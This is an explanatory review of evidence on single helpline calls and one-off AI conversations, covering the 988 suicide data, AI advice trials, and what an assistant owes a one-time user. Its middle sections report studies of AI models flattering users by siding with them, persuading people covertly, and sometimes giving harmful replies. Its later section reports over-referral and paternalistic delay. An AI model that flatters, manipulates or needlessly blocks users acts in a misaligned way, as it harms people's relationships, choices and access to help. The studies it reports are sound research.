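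Dropout was one of several reasons why Hoffberg and colleagues rated 80% of studies at high risk of bias. Many studies excluded the callers in most danger, and staff didn't approach the remaining callers consistently. Most researchers didn't adequately account for other explanations of any improvement. Some used unvalidated questionnaires, or raters who knew what the study was testing. Only two of the studies were randomised trials, and about half measured nothing after the call ended. The true benefit of helplines could therefore be quite different from the reported one, though a high risk of bias isn't evidence that they fail.

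In the only study the reviewers rated at low risk of bias, researchers in Hong Kong matched the identity card numbers of older people who used a helpline against coroners' records of suicides over four years. Male users died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. The helpline probably didn't cause these deaths, since people at greater risk are more likely to use one. Identity numbers let the researchers trace users who would never have answered a survey, which a fully anonymous helpline couldn't do. But the researchers still had no comparable group of people who hadn't used the service.

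### Deaths across a whole country

National death records also include people who never gave a helpline their name. In April 2026, Vishal Patel and two colleagues used these records in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* to study suicides after 988 launched. They projected the trend from before July 2022 forward to December 2024, which gave an expected 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34. There were 35,529, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). That is 4,372 fewer than expected, or 11.0%, with a confidence interval from 8.7% to 13.1%.

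News reports give different age ranges. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, gives 15 to 23, but HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline tied to drop in suicides* (2026) also gives 15 to 34. The wider range must be right. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) puts the group's suicide rate at about 15 to 18 per 100,000 a year over this period. At those rates, 35,529 deaths in two and a half years imply a population of roughly 80 to 95 million, far more than the number of Americans aged 15 to 23.

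Patel and his colleagues checked whether something else could explain the drop. Among people aged 65 and over, who are less likely to use 988, suicides were only 4.5% below the projection. Young people's suicides didn't fall in the same way in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis line. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the trend.

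They also compared states. In the ten where answered calls increased most, by 146.2%, young people's suicides were 18.2% below the projection. In the ten where calls increased least, by 23.6%, suicides were 10.6% below it. We would expect this difference if the calls were saving lives, but suicides were well below the projection even where there were few extra calls. A straight line through the two results implies that a state with no extra calls would still have had about 9% fewer suicides than projected. Two groups of states can't establish such a line, and the new service could have helped in other ways, such as by giving each caller better support. Still, much of the decline may have had another cause.

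Several other things could explain the decline in youth suicides after 988 launched. The Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline* quotes Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work, who points to the optimism people felt as the pandemic ended. New prevention programmes were also starting in schools and on social media. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy, told Scientific American that the states where 988 grew most may also have been investing more in suicide prevention generally. The researchers acknowledge that an observational study can't rule out such causes.

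The choice of age group raises a further doubt. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the team examined all ages together, and that the large decline appeared only after they separated the groups. The more groups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a big difference in one of them by chance, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for that. But there was good reason to look at young adults, because they had taken up the new number most readily.

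The study compares an expanded service with the older, smaller one. The launch brought a memorable number and more than $1.5 billion for staff and capacity, so even if 988 caused the whole decline, nobody can tell from the death records how much the conversations themselves contributed. The counsellor who spoke to the man at two in the morning also cannot learn from those records whether she asked him the right questions.

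## What happens to people after one conversation with an AI?

Researchers who study AI assistants can randomly assign volunteers to different kinds of conversation and pay them to answer questions again weeks later. Helplines have less freedom to experiment, because they can't leave some calls unanswered to see how those callers get on. Several teams have run such studies of AI assistants, mostly with ordinary adults whose problems weren't urgent.

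### Twenty minutes of advice

The UK AI Security Institute ran the trial closest to everyday use. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,302 adults that broadly matched the UK census. Each person chose a subject (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then chatted for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

The researchers randomly split participants into nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem in their chosen subject, and the instructions to GPT-4o varied between these groups in three ways. The instructions either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, asked for specific steps or general advice, and included or left out the person's details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies and interests.

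Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, as GPT-4o made suggestions there too, about four for every ten exchanges. Of the three settings, only personal details made a reliable difference. When GPT-4o had them, 77.7% of people followed the advice, and when it didn't, 73.6% did.

Most people followed the advice even when the stakes were high. A language model rated the stakes of the main suggestion in each chat by how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people with high-stakes suggestions followed them, as did 62% of those who described their problem as very severe.

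This may be reasonable, since people with serious problems may have received sensible advice, such as to see a doctor, and some may have been planning to go anyway. The researchers relied on people's own reports, so they can't distinguish people who changed their plans from those who did what they already intended, or who gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Two to three weeks after the chat, the advice groups were doing no better than the hobby group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, covering mood, sleep, physical symptoms and other matters, into a single well-being score. Straight after the chat, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes discussing a problem. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. About 6% to 8% of people in every group, including the hobby group,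 had become noticeably more depressed or anxious.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was also true in the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

### What the hobby group can't show

We can't tell from this trial whether talking to an AI affects well-being, because everyone in it talked to one. Suppose the average person would have lost two points of well-being over those weeks without any conversation, and either kind of chat prevented the loss. Both groups would end where they started, with no difference between them. The results would be the same if well-being would have stayed level anyway and neither chat had any effect.

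To tell these apart, researchers would need another group that filled in the questionnaires without chatting. The hobby group only lets them test whether discussing a problem with GPT-4o improves well-being more than a pleasant chat with it does.

General well-being is also a crude measure of how much advice helps. Someone who learns how to ask for a pay rise may sleep no better that month but earn more the following year. Two or three weeks is too soon to see that, and a mood questionnaire would probably miss it even later.

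The participants used a safer system than the public did. A smaller model checked each of GPT-4o's replies, and if it flagged one as harmful, GPT-4o generated another. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one. Telling GPT-4o to put safety first made no measurable difference to this rate.

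At a rate of about one in a hundred, a million similar conversations would include about 9,600 with a potentially harmful reply. The true figure could be higher, because the count includes only replies the filter caught. The experts who labelled the filter's training examples also often disagreed about what was harmful. Because the filter blocked the replies it caught, the trial can't show how many people would have acted on them.

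The trial also leaves out the people for whom bad advice would be most dangerous. The volunteers weren't patients, mostly had minor problems, and were told to treat the advice with caution. Few of the questions called for technical knowledge. The antidepressant user from earlier needs correct facts about a particular drug, and the trial didn't test whether GPT-4o could supply them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

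When someone asks about a quarrel, the assistant hears only one side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the assistant simply agrees. They first tested 11 models on questions about people's behaviour, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

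The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. To limit distress, the researchers asked for fairly minor conflicts in which it wasn't obvious who was to blame, according to their 2025 preprint.

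After the live chat, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had used the critical one. They were also half a point, or about 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This gap was larger in the imagined disputes, at 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

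No group received a neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. An assistant that tries to stay out of a quarrel by saying little about who was at fault may therefore still seem to agree with the user.

The researchers also measured willingness to repair only at the end of the session, so they don't know whether anyone later apologised, or whether people who felt vindicated changed their minds.

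After the live chat, participants rated the replies of the model that agreed with them 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. User satisfaction at the end of a chat is therefore a poor guide to whether the advice was good, which is a problem for companies that train models on user approval.

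### Single sessions built to help

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot with a much stricter plan than the fairly simple instructions GPT-4o had in the advice trial. Their app, overit, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guide users through a conversation of about 20 minutes. The user first describes the breakup. The chatbot then looks for a painful belief behind the distress, such as "I'm not good enough", asks about the evidence for and against it, and suggests other ways to see what happened. At the end, it asks the user what feels different.

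To keep the model from simply agreeing with users, overit runs it twice each turn, with separate instructions. One run writes the reply, and the other checks whether the conversation has reached milestones such as finding the belief and questioning it.

The trial enrolled 254 adults in Britain and the United States. About half had the chat, and the rest only answered surveys. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chat group and 3.7 in the survey group, a standardised mean difference of −0.70. After about 36 days, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the standardised difference had shrunk to −0.26.

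The people who had chatted hadn't relapsed, but the others had started to catch up, since most people recover from a breakup with time. If the result holds, the chatbot brought recovery forward by a few weeks, which is worthwhile even if both groups eventually recover equally well.

The true effect is probably weaker than −0.70, though. A third of the participants dropped out before the one-week survey. The survey group had no conversation, so any sympathetic chat might have worked as well. Only the chat group saw a "breakup recovery score", which may have influenced their later answers. The breakups had happened nearly 18 months earlier on average, and almost a third of participants had a new partner. The results therefore offer little guidance about the man who called a crisis line a week after his partner left.

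*Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison. The researchers built GUIDE, which creates a short stress exercise to suit each user's situation, and tested it against another AI programme that helps users rethink negative thoughts. In the study of 237 people, GUIDE reduced stress more, but the paper reports only the immediate effect.

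Immediate effects often don't last. *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026) reports a trial of ten-minute online programmes among 7,505 American adults. Nearly all the programmes left people more hopeful straight away, but only two, Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal and Finding Focus, meaningfully reduced depression a month later, according to 1News' *Can online programmes to tackle depression actually help* (2026). Northwestern University's *A Megastudy of Single-Session Interventions for Depression* lists a writing exercise with AI support among the 12.

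### One chat or a month of them

Much of the worry about chatbots concerns people who grow attached to them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether one conversation is enough to create that attachment. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. By changing its strength, they made versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship.

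Two trials had people talk to versions of an AI model that differed in warmth. In one, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. In this second group, the model's warmth made no detectable difference after a month. People who had talked to a warm model and people who had talked to a cold one had similar emotional and social health, wanted AI companionship about equally, and were about equally likely to believe that AI is conscious.

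After a month of regular use, people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and wanted AI companionship more by a similar amount, but their health was no better. They also got used to the warmth. In the first session they found the model 11 points more engaging than users of the cold versions did, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

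Like the advice trial, these trials had no group that never used an AI, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one chat or a month of them. But they did randomise the AI's warmth within each trial, so the results are fairly good evidence that one friendly conversation doesn't create lasting attachment, which seems to take repeated use.

One chat may affect where people go for help next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI. Yet those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose one in the future, whichever they had originally wanted.

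Shi and colleagues asked about this straight after the chat, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could wear off. In a separate 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations were personal. An assistant that advises someone to talk to a friend may therefore make them a little less likely to do so if they come back to chat every evening.

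### How long a changed mind lasts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a model that argued for one side. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in their opinions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months. A single conversation with AI had moved people's opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately afterwards, but only 1.9 points remained at follow-up. Human persuaders, including champion debaters, had moved people by 7.3 points, and their effect was no longer detectable.

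Small hints spread over many chats seem to do much less than one focused conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, where it fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had one openly persuasive conversation.

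One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the first group never saw it mentioned. Advice is different because the user raises the subject, so someone who asks whether to leave a job has already started the kind of focused conversation that changes minds.

Changing what people do may work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade UK adults to sign a real petition. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people saying they had signed. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

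Packing a conversation with facts changed people's opinions more than any other approach, but it did the least to get them to sign a petition. Opinion surveys therefore can't replace checks on what people did. Signing a petition takes little effort, however, so these results may not apply to leaving a job or stopping a drug.

Hackenburg and Wagner's team also tested requests for money. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about donating gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had chatted about something else. When the researchers gave them another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect.

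### Do the results apply to newer models?

The trials used models of very different ages.

| Subject | Researchers | Models | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | Two to three weeks |
| Real conflicts | Cheng and colleagues | A modified model, as sycophantic as commercial ones | Straight after |
| Breakups | Menzel and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 36 days |
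| Warm and cold chatbots | Kirk and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | About a month |
| Emotional support | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 | Straight after |
| Petitions | Hackenburg and colleagues | Several, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Straight after |
| Political opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues | Several, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 | Five to ten months |
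| Basic income | Velez and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 5 | End of the eight weeks |

The version of GPT-4o in the advice trial dates from May 2024, so it was more than two years old by late 2026. Its rate of harmful replies may not hold for current models, which may make fewer mistakes or different ones. How often models side with users may also have changed, because developers can alter that through training. But if a current model tells someone that they were right to shout at their sister, the effect on that person probably depends more on the words than on which model wrote them.

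Newer models are likely to persuade people too. Models from several companies did, and I expect newer ones to be at least as good at it. People may also follow advice more often now. In the advice trial, a few questionnaire answers raised the rate by four points, and an assistant with stored memory can have far more information about the user.

Well-being is the hardest to predict. A better model might do people more good by asking the question that GPT-4o missed or explaining a drug more accurately. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the advice trial with a current model and include a group that doesn't chat at all.

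### Acting on advice and benefiting from it

The evidence that one conversation can change what people do is stronger than the evidence that it leaves them better off for long. This is partly because researchers counted signatures within minutes but looked for benefits weeks later, when other events had had time to obscure them. None of the trials checked whether the advice got users what they wanted, such as a better job or an end to a quarrel.

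Even so, an action can have consequences long after the conversation stops influencing the person. Save the Children kept the donations even though, months later, the donors were no more inclined than anyone else to give again. If an assistant convinces the antidepressant user to stop tonight, they may have doubts by the weekend, but they could already be in withdrawal by then. An appointment it convinces them to book with their doctor will also still be there after they forget why the advice seemed so persuasive.

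## What should the assistant do in its one conversation?

At nine in the evening, a 28-year-old man tells an assistant that his stomach has hurt since lunch. He blames the prawns and asks whether he can just sleep it off. He adds that he has to work in the morning and has worked every day since March, including weekends. He is probably right about the prawns, but early appendicitis can also begin as a vague pain in the middle of the belly, and an inflamed appendix can burst if it isn't treated.

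One conversation can change what he does tonight, so what the assistant says matters. People who have thought hard about one-off help would give him quite different replies.

### Four views of the job

The simplest view is that he asked a question and should get an answer. The assistant tells him it's most likely the food, mentions the less likely explanations, and leaves the decision to him. He can feel the pain and knows what he would lose by missing a shift, while the assistant knows only what he wrote in a few sentences. People also ask assistants questions that nobody else may take seriously. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients who kept diaries of how they used language models asked about things that embarrassed them or that a doctor might dismiss as trivial. One woman recovering from surgery wanted to know whether she could do housework, and telling her to ask her doctor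 would not have helped her much.

OpenAI leans towards this view. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists users' freedom first among its general principles. If someone asks whether to buy a company's stock, OpenAI considers it a failure for the model to say only that it isn't a financial adviser. But respecting someone's judgement can also mean not answering. When a user asks "Should I break up with him?", OpenAI wants the model to help them think about what has changed, and treats a plain yes as a violation.

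An emergency doctor would worry that nobody has examined the man. The assistant can't press on his belly, so on this view its job is to make him safe and hand him over to someone who can. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, turned this approach into a four-step instruction for models. The model should first ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem is, then tell the person if they plan to do something unsafe. Next, it should direct them to the right level of care, without sending everyone to hospital. Finally, it should give them a short summary to read out to a clinician.

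A referral helps only if the person follows it up, and many crisis-line callers never do. Single-session therapists therefore try to finish one useful thing before the client leaves. For the man, that could be a plan for the night: what he will drink, when he will wake up to check the pain, and who would drive him to hospital. He can use the plan even if he never opens the chat again.

None of these replies mentions the weekends. Working seven days a week may harm him more over ten years than tonight's stomach ache, and a helper who wanted his life to go as well as possible would at least consider bringing it up. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one mode that they optimise for long-term well-being instead of the user's approval of the next reply. They point out that we trust mentors and therapists partly because they will tell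 us things we don't want to hear.

Critics might disagree with Anderson about how far an assistant should push, but the proposal sets limits. Users would opt in and could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to give a short reason whenever it pushed back, and the user could overrule it.

All four views allow the assistant to tell the man that it's probably the food. They differ on what it should say next, which could be the odds of something worse, the number of a nurse he can ring tonight, a suggestion to set an alarm for two o'clock, or a question about his weekends.

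Long-term welfare is a sensible standard for comparing replies about the user's stomach pain, because doctors have followed many patients with stomach pain and know roughly how they fare. It's a much weaker guide to replies about his working life. The assistant doesn't know whether he is saving for a house, distracting himself from a divorce or enjoying the work, so it can do little better than guess how a remark about weekends would affect him.

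### One message, 1,000 senders

If 1,000 people sent the man's message word for word, they would all get the same reply, apart from some randomness in the wording. Choosing a reply therefore means choosing a policy for everyone who sends that message.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 2% of 1,000 senders have a serious illness, so 20 are ill and 980 are healthy. No wording can reassure the 980 without also reassuring the 20. An ill person who goes untreated suffers 100 units of harm, all of which an urgent visit would prevent. The visit itself causes 3 units of harm in time, money and worry. If the reply includes safety-netting, 5% of the healthy people go in needlessly.

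| Policy | Visits | Ill people left untreated | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure everyone | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Send everyone in at once | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 |
| Safety-net, and half of the ill act on it | 59 | 10 | 1,177 | 1.18 |
| Safety-net, and 80% of the ill act on it | 65 | 4 | 595 | 0.60 |
| Check on everyone the next day, which catches 95% of the ill and costs 0.2 each | 68 | 1 | 504 | 0.50 |

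Sending everyone in is the only policy here that leaves nobody untreated, but it has the highest average cost. Better safety-netting brings the largest gain that depends on the reply's quality. Getting 80% of the ill to act instead of half lowers the average cost from 1.18 to 0.60. Adding a next-day check lowers it by only about another 0.09 if the safety-netting is good, but by 0.67 if it is poor.

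The assistant's best estimate of the man's risk is the average risk among the 1,000 strangers, even though he asked only about himself, until he reveals something that sets him apart from them.

### When to send someone at once

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability of serious illness, *L* the harm if it goes untreated, and *v* the cost of a visit. Let *a* be the share of ill people who go in after the reply, *r* the share of healthy people who go in needlessly, and *c* the cost of any later check. Then

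average cost = *c* + *p* × (*av* + (1 − *a*)*L*) + (1 − *p*)*rv*

The middle term covers people who are ill, who bear either the burden of a visit or the full harm. The last term covers needless visits. With good safety-netting and no check, the total is 0.02 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.98 × 0.05 × 3, or 0.595.

Sending everyone in costs *v* per person. To find where the two policies cost the same, set the average cost equal to *v* and collect the terms that contain *p*:

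*v*(1 − *r*) − *c* = *p* × ((1 − *a*)*L* + (*a* − *r*)*v*)

Dividing gives the probability above which it's best to send someone at once:

*p*<sub>send</sub> = (*v*(1 − *r*) − *c*) / ((1 − *a*)*L* + (*a* − *r*)*v*)

With poor safety-netting, this is 2.85 / 51.35, or about 6%. With good safety-netting, it's 2.85 / 22.25, or about 13%, and with the next-day check, it's 2.65 / 7.7, or about 34%. The better the plan for catching mistakes, the more risk it makes sense to accept before sending someone in, so a helper who can't check the next day should send people in at lower probabilities than one who can.

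If the only alternative is reassurance alone, *a*, *r* and *c* are all zero and the threshold falls to *v*/*L*, or 3%. This matches a classic rule by the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives as 1/(1 + B/H). B is what an ill person gains from treatment, here 97, and H is what a healthy person loses from it, here 3.

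Below a lower threshold, when fewer than about one sender in 500 is ill, plain reassurance is better because even good safety-netting causes more trouble through needless visits than it prevents. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, describes a similar pair of probability thresholds for doctors, who needn't do anything below the lower one, can treat without testing above the higher one, and should investigate in between. An assistant can't run tests, so in that middle range it asks questions and safety-nets.

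These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. The example assumes that an ill person who waits for a warning sign does as well as one who seeks care immediately. If waiting adds a harm of 20 even for those who act on the sign, the threshold with good safety-netting drops from 13% to about 7%. It would be lower still for a possible stroke, where minutes matter.

The threshold also depends on the user's circumstances. If the burden of a visit is 10 for the man instead of 3, because he'd lose a day's pay and perhaps his job, the threshold rises to about 35%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this reason, so that patients who mind the burdens of treatment more have a higher threshold. The arithmetic therefore supports the view that assistants should respect users' judgement, because only the man can say how burdensome a visit would be for him.

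Doctors haven't widely used the threshold model, partly because the thresholds it produces often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. An assistant also can't be sure of *p*, since it's unlikely to have good data on people who think prawns caused their symptoms. The example is more useful for deciding what a reply should contain than for calculating whom to send for medical care.

### What the assistant owes the sender

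People who hold any of the four views could accept most of the obligations below, though for different reasons.

The assistant should ask for the fact that would change its answer. Suppose it asks whether the pain has moved to the lower right of the belly, a typical sign of appendicitis. Fifty of the 1,000 senders answer yes, and 15 of those (30%) are ill. This is well above the 13% threshold, so all 50 should go in now. Only five of the other 950 are ill, so safety-netting is enough for them. The average loss falls from 0.60 to 0.40, lower than with the next-day check. A question can't bring this improvement if every answer leads to the same advice.

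Models often fail to ask questions before giving advice. Hua and colleagues tested three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four invented patients. One patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and strange breathing, which together suggest ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The models' first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 conversations without the four-step instruction, and in none with it.

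But the instruction didn't reliably get the models to ask the right question. In a further test, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked. Before the patient volunteered that they had skipped their insulin, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. All the models recognised the danger once they knew about the skipped insulin.

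*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger test of 11 models. The models asked for more information in only 19.0% of the cases where they should have. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. More capable models released since then may ask more often.

It's less clear whether the question should come before any advice. The four-step instruction puts it first. OpenAI generally wants its models to attempt an answer while asking, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful. In the example above, anyone who closes the window on seeing a question leaves without advice, and is no better off than someone who received bare reassurance. If more than about 12% of senders do that, the question does more harm than good. The safest course is to put one line of warning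 next to the question, which Hua and colleagues also accept.

While facts are still missing, the assistant should prefer steps that the user can undo, because it will never get the chance to correct a mistake itself. Waiting isn't always reversible, since an appendix can burst overnight and the deadline for appealing a dismissal can pass while someone thinks it over.

The assistant also has to tell the user how unsure it is. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. The assistant should therefore tell the man that the prawns are only the most likely explanation.

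OpenAI also ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer. That ranking is doubtful for one-off advice. "Probably the food" is wrong for the 20 ill senders, but if the answer also lists clear warning signs and 80% of those senders act on them, 16 still get treatment. With no answer, they would have only their own guess, which was also the food.

Safety-netting makes an uncertain answer safe enough to give. The man's warning signs would include pain that gets worse when he walks or coughs. He also needs a time limit, because pain that doesn't improve might never seem alarming enough to act on.

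When an instruction is easy to get wrong and the mistake would be dangerous, the assistant should check that the user has understood it. In the Dutch trial of teach-back, the corrections were often small, such as taking a medicine three times a day instead of twice. Mahajan and colleagues had nurses do the checking because they thought patients would be less embarrassed to get an answer wrong in front of a nurse than a doctor. People may be even less embarrassed with a chatbot. But typing an explanation takes more effort than saying one, so it makes sense to ask only about the detail that matters, with a question such as "What would make you go in tonight?"

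If someone else needs to take over, the assistant should make the hand-off usable. If it only says "see a professional", the user still has to work out which one, how soon and what to tell them. A short summary with the timeline, the worrying facts and the open questions solves part of that problem. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction contained such a summary, and none of the 12 without it did. The instruction included a request for one, so this mainly shows that models will write summaries on request. Nobody independently rated whether a clinician would find them useful.

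Finally, the assistant must not promise later contact that won't happen. A kind-sounding "I'll check on you tomorrow" may lead someone who believes it to stop watching for warning signs and wait for a message. If that reduced the share of ill people who act from 80% to 50%, the average harm would nearly double. The assistant can suggest an alarm, or ask whether a flatmate could check on him.

### A resignation email

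The same obligations apply outside medicine. In this invented conversation, a woman writes on a Wednesday night: "My manager tore into me in front of everyone again. I'm done. Write me a resignation email, I'm sending it tonight."

The assistant writes the email, four polite sentences with a blank for her last working day. Above the email it asks, "Before you send this, does anything depend on your still working there on a certain date, like a bonus, a visa or health insurance?" It doesn't ask what the manager said or whether she has tried talking to him, because neither answer would change whether tonight is a good time to send the email. It also doesn't call him a bully, because it has heard only her side.

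"Ugh," she replies. "My bonus comes on the 30th. It's like two months' salary."

The assistant explains that some employers withhold a bonus from anyone who has given notice, even if they still work there on the day it is paid. It hasn't seen her contract, so it can't tell whether her employer does. "You can send this tomorrow just as easily, but you may not be able to take it back," it adds, and suggests that she save the draft and read the bonus clause in the morning. She may want to wait for the money if the clause excludes people who have given notice, but otherwise the bonus is no reason to delay.

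The assistant also tells her what would show that waiting is a mistake. If the manager threatens her, or she is too anxious about work to sleep, two months' salary may not be worth waiting for, and she should talk to a doctor or an employment adviser before the 30th. Then the assistant asks what she will look for in the contract.

"That I'm still employed on the 30th," she writes.

She has missed the important detail, so the assistant replies, "Not quite. You could still be working there on the 30th and lose the bonus because you'd already resigned. The word to look for is 'notice'."

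She doesn't trust the company's personnel department, so she asks who else could help if she can't understand the clause. The assistant suggests her union, or a free employment advice service if she isn't in one, and writes a note for her to paste: "I want to resign. My bonus is due on the 30th. Can my employer withhold it if I give notice before then? The clause is below." Finally, it tells her that it won't find out how this goes, so she should put the 30th in her calendar now and keep the draft with it.

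The assistant never told her whether to leave, and she may still send the email at midnight. If she does, she'll know it could cost her two months' salary, which she hadn't considered when she opened the chat.

### Where these obligations can go wrong

An assistant that takes warnings and hand-offs seriously could send too many people to professionals. Models differed widely on this in *CARE-Bench*. With the short safety instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend professional care in 5.5% of the cases that needed it, but recommended it in 56.9% of the cases that didn't need it or didn't yet contain enough information to tell. Gemini Pro recommended care in only 14.6% of that second group, but failed to recommend it in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

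An assistant can also over-refer some users and still miss emergencies in others. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which the tool underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. More caution in every case would have reduced the first error but increased the second, while asking users better questions could reduce both.

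Needless referrals can also make later ones less effective. Hospital staff who hear too many low-value alarms start to ignore them, and a user whose assistant has twice sent them to hospital for indigestion may well ignore the third warning. The example's figure of 3 for a visit leaves out this effect, so it probably understates the downside of sending people in.

Paternalism is harder to rule out, because a preference for reversible steps can become a preference for doing nothing. Staying another month in a bad job or a bad marriage nearly always looks easier to reverse than leaving. An assistant that kept recommending one more month would be steering people's lives while appearing merely careful. In the resignation example, the delay had a stated reason and an end date, and the woman could ignore it. Those are close to the conditions Anderson and colleagues set for pushing back.

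The man's weekends are a similar test. Lecturing him about overwork would be intrusive, but the assistant could offer to talk about his hours another time, and he could ignore the offer. A younger user might need more than an offer. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, whose developmental needs differ from those of adults.

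Questions can also feel intrusive, and the useful ones are sometimes the most personal. One patient invented by Hua and colleagues has a sore leg and thinks she has pulled a muscle. She has just been on a long journey and takes hormonal contraception, both of which make a blood clot more likely. Asking whether she is on the pill may seem odd to her unless the assistant explains why it's asking.

Asking more questions doesn't always get more information. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on reports of patient safety incidents with facts missing. The strongest models asked about one question per missing fact, while several others often asked none. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, usually asked four or more but recovered very few of the missing facts. An assistant should therefore ask one or two questions that could change the advice, and still give useful advice to someone who won't answer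 them.

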